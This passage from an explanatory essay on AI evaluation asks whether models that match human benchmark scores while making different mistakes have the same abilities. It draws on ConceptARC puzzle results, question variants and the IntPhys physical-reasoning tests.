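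Different mistakes are weak evidence against this reading, because people make different mistakes from each other too. We may also judge people and models by different standards. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect scores from models while ignoring people's own errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, a reviewer attributed 244 of people's 248 wrong answers to human error. One mistake was leaving out or adding a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence, but we wouldn't conclude from this that people can't recognise capital letters. It would be fair to give models the same benefit of the doubt for similar mistakes.

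The other reading is that a model with the same score but different mistakes is using a different method, which may work on fewer kinds of question. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles similar to ARC's but simpler. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of them and people solved 73.0%, although o3 received the grids as numbers and people saw them as pictures.

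The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer, and the models' rules reflected the intended idea much less often than people's. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule worked on all the examples but produced the wrong final grid.

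The same study found that accuracy scores also understated ability. When o3 had to work from pictures without running code, it solved about 6% of the puzzles, yet many of the models' rules for the pictures captured the right idea. The models often understood the puzzle but couldn't produce the correct grid.

### What happens when the questions change?

The two readings predict different results on altered questions. If the model has the ability, a change that leaves the underlying problem the same should lower its score no more than it lowers people's. If it relies on a narrower cue, its score should fall more than people's, especially when the change removes the cue. For example, suppose we remove one domino from the middle of a long row. Someone who pictures the dominoes falling will see that the chain now stops at the gap, but a model that has learned that long rows usually fall over will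 give the same answer as before.

Some results favour the first reading. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the 12 most reliable models did almost as well on the variants as on the original questions, differing by at most 4.5 points when all four attempts had to succeed. But the changes were mild, and the researchers chose both the originals and the variants because some model had failed them. According to *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025), GPT-4 also reached about human level on letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet once it could run code. A low score without code could therefore reflect trouble keeping track of letters more than an inability to see the pattern.

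Other results favour the second. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 8% of the models' wrong answers came from accepting a false premise or answering a familiar version of the question, such as giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. In physical reasoning, the earlier version of V-JEPA nearly solved the original IntPhys test but was close to guessing on IntPhys 2, where people still did well. IntPhys 2 has more complicated scenes as well as new questions, so the drop could have more than one cause. Still, what V-JEPA had learned from simple scenes didn't carry over to the harder ones as people's knowledge did.
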